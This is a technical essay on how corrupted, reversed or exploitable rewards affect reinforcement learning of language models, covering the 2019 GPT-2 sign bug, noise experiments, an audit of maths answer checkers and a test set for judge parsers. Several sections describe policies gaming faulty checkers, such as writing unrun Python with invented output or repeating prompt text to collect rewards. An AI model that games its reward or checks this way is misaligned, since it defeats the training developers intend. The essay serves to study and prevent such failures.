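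When responses to the same prompt are scored on different scales, a 5 out of 5 can rank below a 6 out of 10, and every method can learn the wrong order. Reversing the scores puts every comparison in the wrong order. In DPO, the worst response becomes the chosen one. In GRPO, the advantages keep their size but change sign, whether or not they are divided by the group's standard deviation. A reward model learns to give its highest scores to the worst answers.

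### OpenAI's overnight training run

A reversal of this kind affected an entire training run at OpenAI in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People, rather than a judge model, picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. The researchers rescaled the reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, which would remove any shift or stretch but not a reversal.

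Rewarding positive sentiment alone would lead to incoherent text, because a string of happy words can score well. The training objective therefore included a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for a continuation, $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives it, and $\rho$ is the probability the original GPT-2 gave it. If the policy makes a continuation ten times as likely as GPT-2 did, it loses $2.3\beta$ of reward. The average of $\log(\pi/\rho)$ over the policy's own text is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from GPT-2's, so researchers call the term the KL penalty. The penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

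Then someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, whereas flipping the reward alone would normally have produced incoherent text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account.

The account is confusing at first, because flipping both terms of the formula gives $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$. That rewards drift and should produce gibberish. The most natural explanation is that the bug reversed the whole of $R$ and separately reversed the penalty inside it:

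$$-\left(r + \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}\right) = -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

The two reversals of the penalty cancel out, so it works as intended and only $r$ is reversed. This explanation is a reconstruction. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a later retelling, says that OpenAI never revealed the exact details and suggests that someone may have deleted a minus sign. Losing a minus sign in front of $r$ alone would have had the same effect on the text, but it wouldn't explain the change in the penalty's sign that OpenAI reported.

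Suppose, for example, that only three continuations are possible and $\beta$ is 1. With the correct objective, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to $\rho e^{r/\beta}$. With both reversals, the probability is proportional to $\rho e^{-r/\beta}$ instead.

| Continuation | Original probability | Reward $r$ | Correct objective | Only the whole of $R$ reversed | Both reversals |
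|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 70% | 2 | 99.2% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Nasty | 29.9% | −2 | 0.8% | 0% | 95.8% |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | 0 | 0.02% | 100% | 0.04% |

If only the whole objective is reversed, the policy produces gibberish because the original model assigns it such a low probability. With both reversals, gibberish stays rare, and the policy produces the fluent text that people like least.

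At OpenAI, a reversed sign rewarded a model for sexually explicit text, which the instructions had told people to rate very low. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only after the run had finished. The bug didn't stop the program, and the text was still fluent, so an automatic check for garbled output would have passed. The reward curve might not have helped either, depending on which score the code logged. The reward model's original score would have fallen steadily, but the reversed reward would have risen as in a healthy run.

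Ziegler and colleagues suggested a safeguard like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to stop an assembly line. It would have let anyone rating the text stop the training. This works only if the raters see new output during training, as they did in some of the project's other experiments. If a judge model does the rating, someone also has to program a way for it to stop the run. Otherwise the judge would keep giving the explicit text very low grades, and the code would keep turning them into rewards.

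A quick test before training could have caught the reversed reward: run one good and one terrible continuation through the finished code and check which scores higher. This test would not have checked the penalty's sign, because the policy and the original model are identical at the start of training, which makes the log ratio zero. Testing the penalty requires a policy that has already changed, or made-up probabilities.

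## Experiments that corrupt rewards on purpose

The documented bugs show how wrong rewards get into training, but rarely how much harm those rewards did. Argilla's comparison of Notus and Zephyr, for example, changed too many other things to isolate the effect of the false 10s. Measuring the harm takes a controlled experiment, in which researchers corrupt a known share of a reward they trust and compare the resulting model with one trained on the clean reward.

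These experiments mostly use maths and programming problems, because a program can check the answer. A correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so only two errors are possible. A *false positive* gives 1 to a wrong response, and a *false negative* gives 0 to a correct one.

### How much signal survives random errors

Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Call the false-positive rate FPR and the false-negative rate FNR. A correct response then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. With a perfect checker these averages differ by 1. With errors, they differ by

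$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

GRPO subtracts the same group mean from every reward, which does not change this difference, and then divides by the standard deviation $s$. In a large group, correct responses therefore have an average advantage $J/s$ higher than wrong ones.

For example, a policy might answer a hard prompt correctly 10 times in 100. If the checker has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, J is 0.7 (1 − 0.2 − 0.1).

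| | Perfect checker | Noisy checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses rewarded (of 10) | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong responses rewarded (of 90) | 0 | 18 |
| Mean reward | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Average advantage, correct responses | 3.00 | 1.42 |
| Average advantage, wrong responses | −0.33 | −0.16 |

Two thirds of the noisy checker's rewards go to wrong responses. Training still favours correct responses, because each has a 90% chance of a reward, compared with 20% for a wrong one. But the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses shrinks from 3.33 to 1.58, less than half its original size. J, the difference between the two chances, is 0.7, which alone would reduce the gap to 70% of its original size. The larger standard deviation of the rewards accounts for the rest of the reduction.

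If J is 0, a wrong response is as likely to earn a reward as a correct one, and training favors neither. If J is negative, wrong responses earn rewards more often and the policy gets worse. A fully reversed reward, like the one in OpenAI's 2019 run, corresponds to a J of −1.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for a whole GRPO run. In their model, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, and errors only slow training, with a J of 0.5 roughly doubling the number of steps. This holds only without a KL penalty. With one, training stops where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J puts that point closer to the original model.

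Researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. Each result is an average over five runs.

| J | FPR | FNR | Validation problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
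| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The order is as predicted. In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, which the formula can also explain. On a prompt that the policy solves 13% of the time, a checker that rewards 70% of wrong answers produces a much larger $s$ than one that misses 70% of correct answers, so its $J/s$ is less than half as large.

In the last row, J was so close to zero that the policy should have changed slowly, but the model lost nearly all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses. Their software gives 0 to any response that exceeds the length limit, which would have pushed J down further. The claim about final accuracy is also still open, because every noisy run was behind the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

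### Flipping 40% of the rewards

If a reward flips with the same probability $p$ for right and wrong responses, J is $1-2p$. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with values of $p$ up to 50%, using Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. The experiments used PPO, an older method that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of from a group of responses. When a question's reward flipped, it flipped for all four responses.

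Before training, the model scored about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with clean rewards raised its score to a peak of 75.85%, and training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions raised it to 72.02%. At 50%, where J is 0, training collapsed.

A loss of under 4 points is small for a J of 0.2. The theory also predicts roughly a fivefold slowdown, but scores levelled off within 150 steps. One explanation is that most of the improvement came from behaviours the model already had, which even a weak signal could bring out.

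Other models were less robust. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions were flipped, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute its poor tolerance to weaker reasoning ability. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That paper's experiments used a KL penalty and left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, so some of the loss may come from the setup. Even so, it is clearly too optimistic to assume as a general rule that random errors only slow training.

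### One response or the whole group

Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single responses to do little more than slow training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found the opposite in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained two models on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and flipped 10% of the results in different patterns. The figures are the best average rewards on 90 validation problems, scored with correct tests.

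| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All responses to a prompt | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| All test results of one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result of one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability $p$, an advantage of $A$ becomes $(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$ on average, so at $p = 10\%$ the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its strength.

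Flipping the reward of a single response can create an update where there should be none. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct. With clean rewards, every advantage is zero, and flipping the whole group's rewards leaves them at zero. But if only one reward flips, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, and training discourages a correct answer. With a 10% flip rate, at least one of the eight rewards flips 57% of the time. These false updates cancel out on average because they hit responses at random, but they add a lot of noise late in training, when the policy solves most prompts.

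A parser reads one judge reply at a time, so its random errors resemble the single-response flips in the table, which are more harmful, more closely than the whole-group flips. Results for whole-group flips, including the 72.02% on MATH-500, may understate the harm of random parsing errors. The size of the difference is uncertain, because most of the single-response figures come from one or two runs.

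Plesner and colleagues also tested higher rates of whole-group flips. Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to 20% noise and lost about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. Their code left one part of the reward uncorrupted, a 0.25 penalty for responses without a code block, so some of the improvement under heavy noise may come from learning to format the answer.

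### A reward for writing "python"

Real checkers seldom make errors at random. A program that accepts only "0.5" will reject "1/2" every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises this objection to experiments that flip rewards at random. Its researchers instead replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered scores across five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

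In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and systematic errors. They call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and *systematic* if it depends on something else about the prompt or response. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO and a correct checker with one error added. The figures are the percentage of test sums solved.

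| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rewards any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Rewards any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
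| Rewards any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The checker that rejected answers containing a LaTeX marker did almost no harm, because the policy stopped using the marker. In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers, though both models still learned to add. A false negative can do lasting damage if the policy cannot avoid it, for instance if the checker rejects every answer to one type of question.

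The word "python" was ruinous because the policy wrote Python code that it couldn't run and made up the output, instead of just adding the word to a normal solution. The checker rewarded this every time, while ordinary arithmetic earned a reward only about a fifth of the time at first, so training pushed the policy towards the code. "Certainly" came at the start of normal, mostly correct working. Training on that word stalled once nearly every response earned a reward, because there was no difference in reward left to learn from. Comparing the stalled result with the untrained score of 20.6 makes it look more impressive than it is, since the untrained Qwen model solves 53.3% of the sums when sampled with less randomness.

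J doesn't predict these results. The checker with the "python" error never rejected a correct answer, so J was 1 − FPR and could not fall below zero. In theory, the worst outcome should have been no learning.

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues use the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. This is the average advantage, calculated with the correct checker, of the responses $S_t$ that contain the trigger:

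$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A negative value means that responses with the trigger are worse than average. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run, and found that the outcome depended on this value and on how often the untrained model wrote the phrase. Four examples:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
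| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

When the checker rewarded the phrase "reason step by", the policy learned to repeat the prompt, which contained those words, instead of answering. At the start of training, this checker rewarded at most about 15% of wrong answers, so J was roughly 0.85 or higher. A developer who measured only the error rate before training would have thought the checker was fairly good. "Let me verify" was about as poor a sign of correctness, but it appeared less often, and the policy stopped using it before the reward could reinforce it.

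Policies failed to exploit the error in two other cases. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error had no effect on it. When the checker rewarded "python" only half the time, the base models did not learn to use it and ended up close to the clean result.

Similar collapses have happened with real judge models. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve responses with typical reasoning openers. After training against this judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty responses. Real errors can also be harmless. A set of weak unit tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20, and the policy did not exploit the tests more over 800 steps.

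### Which parsing bugs a policy can exploit

In these experiments, the response went straight to the checker. With a judge, the parser reads the judge's text instead, so a policy can exploit a parsing bug only if something in its responses leads the judge to write text that triggers the bug. The table sorts the earlier bugs on that basis.

| Bug | Kind of error | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
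| The judge's server fails and the code records 0 | mostly random | little |
| The parser reads a "yes" in bold as "no" | false negative, depends on the judge's formatting | little, unless responses affect the formatting |
| The judge hits its token limit and the code records 0 | false negative, depends on the response | to write responses that are quick to assess |
| The judge hits its token limit and the code records 0.5 | false positive for bad responses | to write bad responses that take long to assess |
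| The parser takes a score the judge quoted from the response | false positive, depends on the response | to give itself a 10 |
| The scale is reversed | every comparison is wrong | to write worse responses |

The J calculation works well for a server failure. Losing a share $f$ of grades at random multiplies the average difference between a good and a bad response by $1-f$, so J is $1-f$. NeMo-Skills' problem with bold verdicts would also be mostly random if the judge used bold regardless of the response. The parser lost about 44% of the positive verdicts, so J would have been about 0.56. That would slow training considerably, but it wouldn't teach the policy anything strange.

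The token limit is more dangerous because the policy can easily change response length, which varies a lot from the start. With a default of 0, the policy can avoid the penalty by writing less, much as Qwen avoided English. A default of 0.5 is closer to the "python" case, because the responses it benefits are usually bad.

The quoted score is the easiest bug to exploit once the policy finds it, but the policy may never find it, because most models don't end their answers with "Score: 10" and training can't reward text that never appears. The bug could go unnoticed through many runs and then do damage when someone trains a model on examples that include self-assessment. I would expect the result to look more like "Certainly" than "python", because a model can add a score to a good answer as easily as to a bad one.

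A reversed scale does damage without a trigger. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which negated rubrics cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less damage. Rewording a single criterion but keeping its old weight is a milder case of the same bug.

The false 10s in UltraFeedback were systematic, since they went to the responses with the lowest grades. But Zephyr trained with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so it never generated new responses during training and learned which ones earned a false 10. A reward model trained on the same pairs would be riskier. If the reward model learned to score empty answers highly, a policy trained against it could learn to produce them.

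### When random rewards raise the score

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported a result in *Spurious Rewards* that seems to contradict all of this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. J was 0, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

Their proposed explanation is that GRPO's clip term, which limits how far one update can change the policy's probabilities, has a bias that strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards contain no information. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in code without running it, and the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. The habit apparently helps that model on MATH-500, but in the experiment with decimal sums, much the same habit led to invented answers and a score near zero.

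The gains often failed to appear with Llama 3 and OLMo 2, as Shao and colleagues point out themselves. According to Gupta and Joshi, they also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer maths competition. Later researchers have proposed other explanations:

- **The model had seen the test.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) makes this case. When its researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
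- **Strong models improve anyway.** Another group calculated that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains and found similar gains outside the Qwen family.
- **The model has to suit the task.** In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model too, but only on two types of task.

These studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and the question is still open. Memorisation probably explains much of the result on MATH-500, but it can't easily explain gains on new tasks.

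Lv and colleagues found something similar a month before *Spurious Rewards*. They rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. The model peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, less than 6 points below the run with correct rewards. Its accuracy then fell because it kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models improved on new problems even when almost all the reference answers used in training were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards on the corrupted training problems but did worse on new ones.

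A benchmark score can rise during training even when the code misreads the rewards. Someone whose parser returned random numbers could have trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, seen a 21-point gain, and concluded that the pipeline worked. A useful control is to run the same training once with random rewards. If the real rewards do no better, either the parser is broken or the benchmark can't measure the difference.

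### Three ways to extract an answer

A faulty parser can still produce a good score, and a small experiment in 2026 suggests that an accurate one can produce a bad score, though the evidence is thin. A researcher had Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct solve school maths problems and compared three rules for reading the answer. The "lenient" rule accepts a response if the correct number appears anywhere in it. The second rule takes the last number, and the third takes the number inside an answer tag. A stronger model identified the answer each of 500 responses gave, and the researcher measured each rule's accuracy with an F1 score, which combines missed and false matches into one number from 0 to 1. The researcher then trained a model with each rule as the reward and tested it on 50 problems.

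| Extraction rule | F1 on 500 responses | Test problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 23 of 50 |
| Lenient | 0.813 | 23 of 50 |
| Last number | 0.938 | 16 of 50 |
| Answer tag | 0.473 | 24 of 50 |

The most accurate rule produced the worst model, but the gap is seven problems from a single training run on 100 problems, which could easily be chance. The ranking also depends on how the models generate their answers. The test used the most likely token at each step, whereas training used random sampling. With sampling, the model trained on the last-number rule scored 32.5%, up from 26.5% before training, and beat the one trained on the answer tag. The test scored these sampled answers with the last-number rule, which may have helped the model trained on it.

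This is no reason to choose a less accurate parser, but it shows that accuracy on a fixed set of responses may not be enough to predict how a parser will behave in training. That is consistent with the much stronger evidence from the trigger words. In the same experiment, when the reward checked only whether the response used the answer tag, tag use rose from 44% to 100% and accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

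### From maths and code to judge scores

Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of tasks and models. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Judges also give grades rather than verdicts of right or wrong, so J doesn't apply directly. Recording a 4 as a 5 is a much smaller error than recording it as a 10. *Noise-corrected GRPO* avoids the problem by converting continuous scores to 0 or 1 at a threshold, but this discards information that many judge pipelines use.

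The few experiments with open-ended tasks suggest that training tolerates fewer reward errors there than in maths. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give helpful answers, using reward models that identified the better of two responses 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. When GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers, the policy from the 85% reward model beat the 75% policy by a net 4% of comparisons and the 65% policy by about 25%. Besides being less accurate, the weakest reward model gave scores that clustered around 0.5.

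Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a judge that read the code and predicted which tests would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then got worse while the judge's rewards kept rising. There was only one run per judge, but this is what you would expect if the policy could exploit the judge's errors.

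The distinction between random and exploitable errors probably carries over to judge scores, because the policy learns from the recorded reward regardless of whether a checker, a judge or a parser caused the error. The specific percentages from these experiments probably don't carry over. None of the experiments put a parsing bug into a judge pipeline and measured the damage. A fairly simple way to do this would be to run each judge reply through a correct parser and a faulty one, train one policy on each set of scores, and compare the policies.

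## An audit of four answer checkers

The experiments in the last section added errors at known rates, but a real answer checker's error rate isn't known in advance. Measuring it normally requires people or a stronger model to re-mark a sample of responses. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this re-marking with a method from software testing that also works on code for reading a judge's score.

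### Rewriting a correct answer

Software testers call the method metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a repost of a 1998 report, proposed it for programs whose correct output is hard to know. For example, you can test a program that calculates sines by running it on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and checking that the results match. The two sines are equal, so you don't need to know the value of either one.

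Xin applied the idea to answer checkers. If the reference answer is 1/2, then "1/2." with a full stop means the same thing, so a checker that rejects it produces a false negative. If a rewrite changes the meaning, such as by adding 1 to the number, accepting it is a false positive. Nobody has to judge individual cases, because the correct verdict follows from how the test was made.

These tests only work if the rewrites are safe. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used them on language models, and a hand check of 967 apparent faults found that only 62% were real. Faulty rewrites were the most common cause of the false alarms. Adding a full stop to a fraction is much less risky than paraphrasing a sentence.

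Xin started with 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from maths datasets, and a program generated the other 2,000, mainly because sets and intervals are rare in the real data. Most of the 43 kinds of rewrite apply only to some answers, so each answer produced about 15 tests per checker. The four checkers together gave 307,420 verdicts, counting crashes and timeouts.

### What the checkers rejected

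Two of the checkers use Math-Verify, Hugging Face's library for marking maths answers, with different settings. One reads only LaTeX, the notation for typesetting formulas, and the other reads only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third checker, from DeepSeek-Math, tidies up both answers and compares the remaining text. The fourth is a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra.

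| Checker | Equivalent rewrites scored | Accepted | Coverage | Accepted, of those judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

All these rewrites mean the same as the reference, so a perfect checker would accept every one. The two settings of the Math-Verify library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of them.

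Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. That setting accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text handling, which is easy to fix, rather than the difficulty of parsing maths.

The 93.0% partly reflects the choice of tests, though. About half of the 31,266 rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, while 2% involved sets. The LaTeX setting rejected set tests about as often (37.5%) as whitespace and punctuation tests (37.2%). In the plain setting, some of the whitespace and punctuation failures may be LaTeX failures. A checker that can't read `\frac{1}{2}` may still accept it when the text is identical to the reference, and adding a full stop breaks that match.

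### What should a checker be able to read?

The number of rewrites in the table varies by checker because Xin scored each one only on the kinds it was supposed to handle. The text comparison, for example, didn't have to recognise 2/4 as 1/2 or handle sets. It rejected all 2,696 of those rewrites, and counting them would lower its acceptance rate from 95.2% to about 87%, about the same as the cascade's. The plain setting's rate would drop to about 42%.

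Xin, the study's only author, calls these exclusions a judgement and published the list so that others can contest it. The results also include a calculation without the generated answers. It is supposed to preserve the ranking, but it puts the cascade slightly ahead of the text comparison, so it's safest to treat the two as tied.

The Math-Verify settings are a more serious problem. Xin describes the LaTeX-only setting as the library's default, but according to Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the default reads both LaTeX and plain expressions. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* also turns on both for the policy's answers. If the combined setting accepted every rewrite that either setting accepts on its own, it would accept about 86% of them. That is only an estimate, because the library doesn't simply pool the two, but the 53.8% figure is clearly a poor guide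 to normal use.

Some rejections are deliberate. If the reference is the interval (1,2), Math-Verify rejects the equivalent answer 1 < x < 2. Hugging Face explains that a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question. A test set needs to record exceptions like this so that no one later mistakes them for bugs and removes them.

### Why 10,001 counts as 10,000

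Three of the checkers rejected every answer that was off by one. The cascade rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upward. Its numerical step uses a relative tolerance of 0.0001, so the difference it allows grows with the size of the numbers. Python's standard function for such comparisons accepts an answer $x$ for a reference $r$ if

$$|x - r| \le 0.0001 \times \max(|x|, |r|).$$

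For 5,000 and 5,001, the allowed difference is about 0.5, so the checker rejects the answer. For 10,000 and 10,001, it is 1.0001, so the answer just passes. With a reference of 1,000,000, any answer within 100 passes.

The cascade accepted 206 of 1,287 off-by-one answers, or 16.0%. It would always reward an off-by-one answer when the correct number is large and never when it is small, so the errors aren't random. A policy can't choose the size of the correct answer, so it can't exploit this error as freely as it could a trigger word, but it could still be rewarded for approximate arithmetic. The simplest fix is to compare whole numbers exactly and keep the tolerance for decimals.

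ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, part of a training framework, uses the same tolerance. To allow for percentages, it also accepts answers that are a hundredth of the reference or a hundred times it, so both 0.5 and 5,000 pass when the reference is 50.

It also extracts the reference answer the same way it extracts the policy's, taking the last number if it finds neither a LaTeX box nor a phrase like "the answer is". If a dataset stores the reference as a bare `\frac{1}{2}`, the code reads it as 2, so it would reject a boxed 1/2 and accept a boxed 2. Checking the bare fraction against itself would miss this bug because both sides become 2. The test set therefore needs wrong answers too, such as a bare 3/2, which the code would also read as 2 and accept.

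### When a crash looks like a correct rejection

A checker that crashes on a wrong answer returns no verdict, so counting the crash as a rejection can understate the false-positive rate. Under that method, a checker that always crashed would have a rate of 0%. If a checker crashes on 90 of 100 wrong answers and accepts 8 of the other 10, its false-positive rate is 8% when crashes count as rejections, but 80% among the verdicts it returned.

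Xin therefore reports coverage separately and calculates no error rate where a checker never returned a verdict. The cascade crashed on all 634 set tests and all 2,062 tests with unreduced fractions. It accepted every equivalent rewrite it judged, so a developer would need to fix the crashes rather than the comparison.

The published figures imply that the cascade and the text comparison failed on almost exactly the same rewrites, although Xin presents them as failing for opposite reasons because the cascade crashes and the text comparison rejects. Where the cascade returned a verdict, the two disagreed on only about 100 rewrites (0.4%). Nearly all of the text comparison's roughly 4,070 rejections must therefore be among the 3,967 rewrites that crashed the cascade.

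Probably the cascade's first two steps produced all the useful results and the third, symbolic algebra, crashed almost every time the code reached it. Xin mentions that results depend on the version of a parsing component, so the installation may have caused the crashes. Coverage of exactly 0% on an entire kind of answer is a good reason to check the installation before blaming the checker.

### Error rates on real responses

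The audit doesn't account for how often policies write each form, and they write some constantly and others hardly ever. An acceptance rate of 79.9% on rewrites therefore doesn't mean that a policy would lose a fifth of its rewards. Xin also ran no training, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real responses that GPT-4o had marked. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct responses on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for MATH-500, with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives.

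*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure of 38.5%, but this is a share of a different total, the 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models marked these responses again, and both considered 87,000 of them correct. A hand check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

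The 14% is a share of correct responses, while the 38.5% is a share of rejected ones. If a fraction $a$ of all responses is correct, the share of rejected responses that were in fact correct is

$$\frac{a \cdot \text{FNR}}{a \cdot \text{FNR} + (1-a)(1-\text{FPR})}.$$

Suppose the checker rejects 14% of correct responses and all wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 responses are correct, it rejects 70 correct and 500 wrong responses, so 12% of its rejections are mistakes. If the policy improves and 800 are correct, it rejects 112 correct and 200 wrong responses, and the share rises to 36% even though the checker hasn't changed.

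The audit's error rates don't establish a lower bound on figures near 38%, although Xin calls them one because real responses differ from the reference in more ways than the rewrites do. The totals are different, and Math-Verify's plain setting rejected 46.2% of its rewrites, which is above 38%.

Errors on real responses can also be rare. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026), a checker failed to remove a degree mark and rejected 62° when the reference was 62. Fixing this changed 237 of 57,600 verdicts, or 0.4%, all from wrong to right. Testing a single rewritten answer would have exposed the bug before training, but some of the study's models had already trained on the faulty rewards.

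In other cases the effect is large. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that scores on hard maths problems rose by 4.66 points on average when the company replaced its leaderboard's old checker and re-marked 3,751 models. DeepSeek models' scores nearly tripled, because the old checker couldn't read the boxed answers they usually gave.

Results for one version of a checker may not hold for another. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) shows Math-Verify rejecting `\dfrac{1}{4}`, which prints the same fraction as `\frac{1}{4}` in a larger size. In the audit, the LaTeX setting accepted that kind of change. A different version or setting could explain the conflict, since Xin tested version 0.9.0, which came out only in January 2026, according to PyPI's *recent updates for math-verify*.

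### A test set for judge parsers

Code that reads a judge's verdict has much the same problems as code that reads a maths answer. The changelog in UK Government BEIS's *MATH* lists fixes for both in a single release of the benchmark in May 2026, one to the handling of dollar signs and spaces in LaTeX and another to the reading of a grader model's final "yes" or "no".

A judge parser is easier to test than a maths checker, because it only has to return the number the judge wrote. The tests below start from a judge's reply that gives a score of 7 out of 10 and vary the wording, markup and punctuation around the score. Most of the formats come from *SLMJury* and from bugs described earlier.

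| The judge's reply ends with | The parser must return |
|---|---|
| `Score: 7` | 7 |
| `Score: 7.` | 7 |
| `Score:7` and two line breaks | 7 |
| `**Score**: 7` | 7 |
| `Score: **7**` | 7 |
| `Score: 7/10` | 7 |
| `Score: 7 out of 10` | 7 |
| `Score: [[7]]` | 7 |
| `Score: \boxed{7}` | 7 |
| `Names 2 of 3 causes. Score: 7` | 7 |
| `The answer ends with "Score: 10". Score: 7` | 7 |
| `My first thought was Score: 4. Final Score: 7` | 7 |
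| `Score: 7-8` | no score |
| `Score: 11` | no score |
| `Score: good` | no score |
| `Score: (1-10)` | no score |
| `Score:` | no score |

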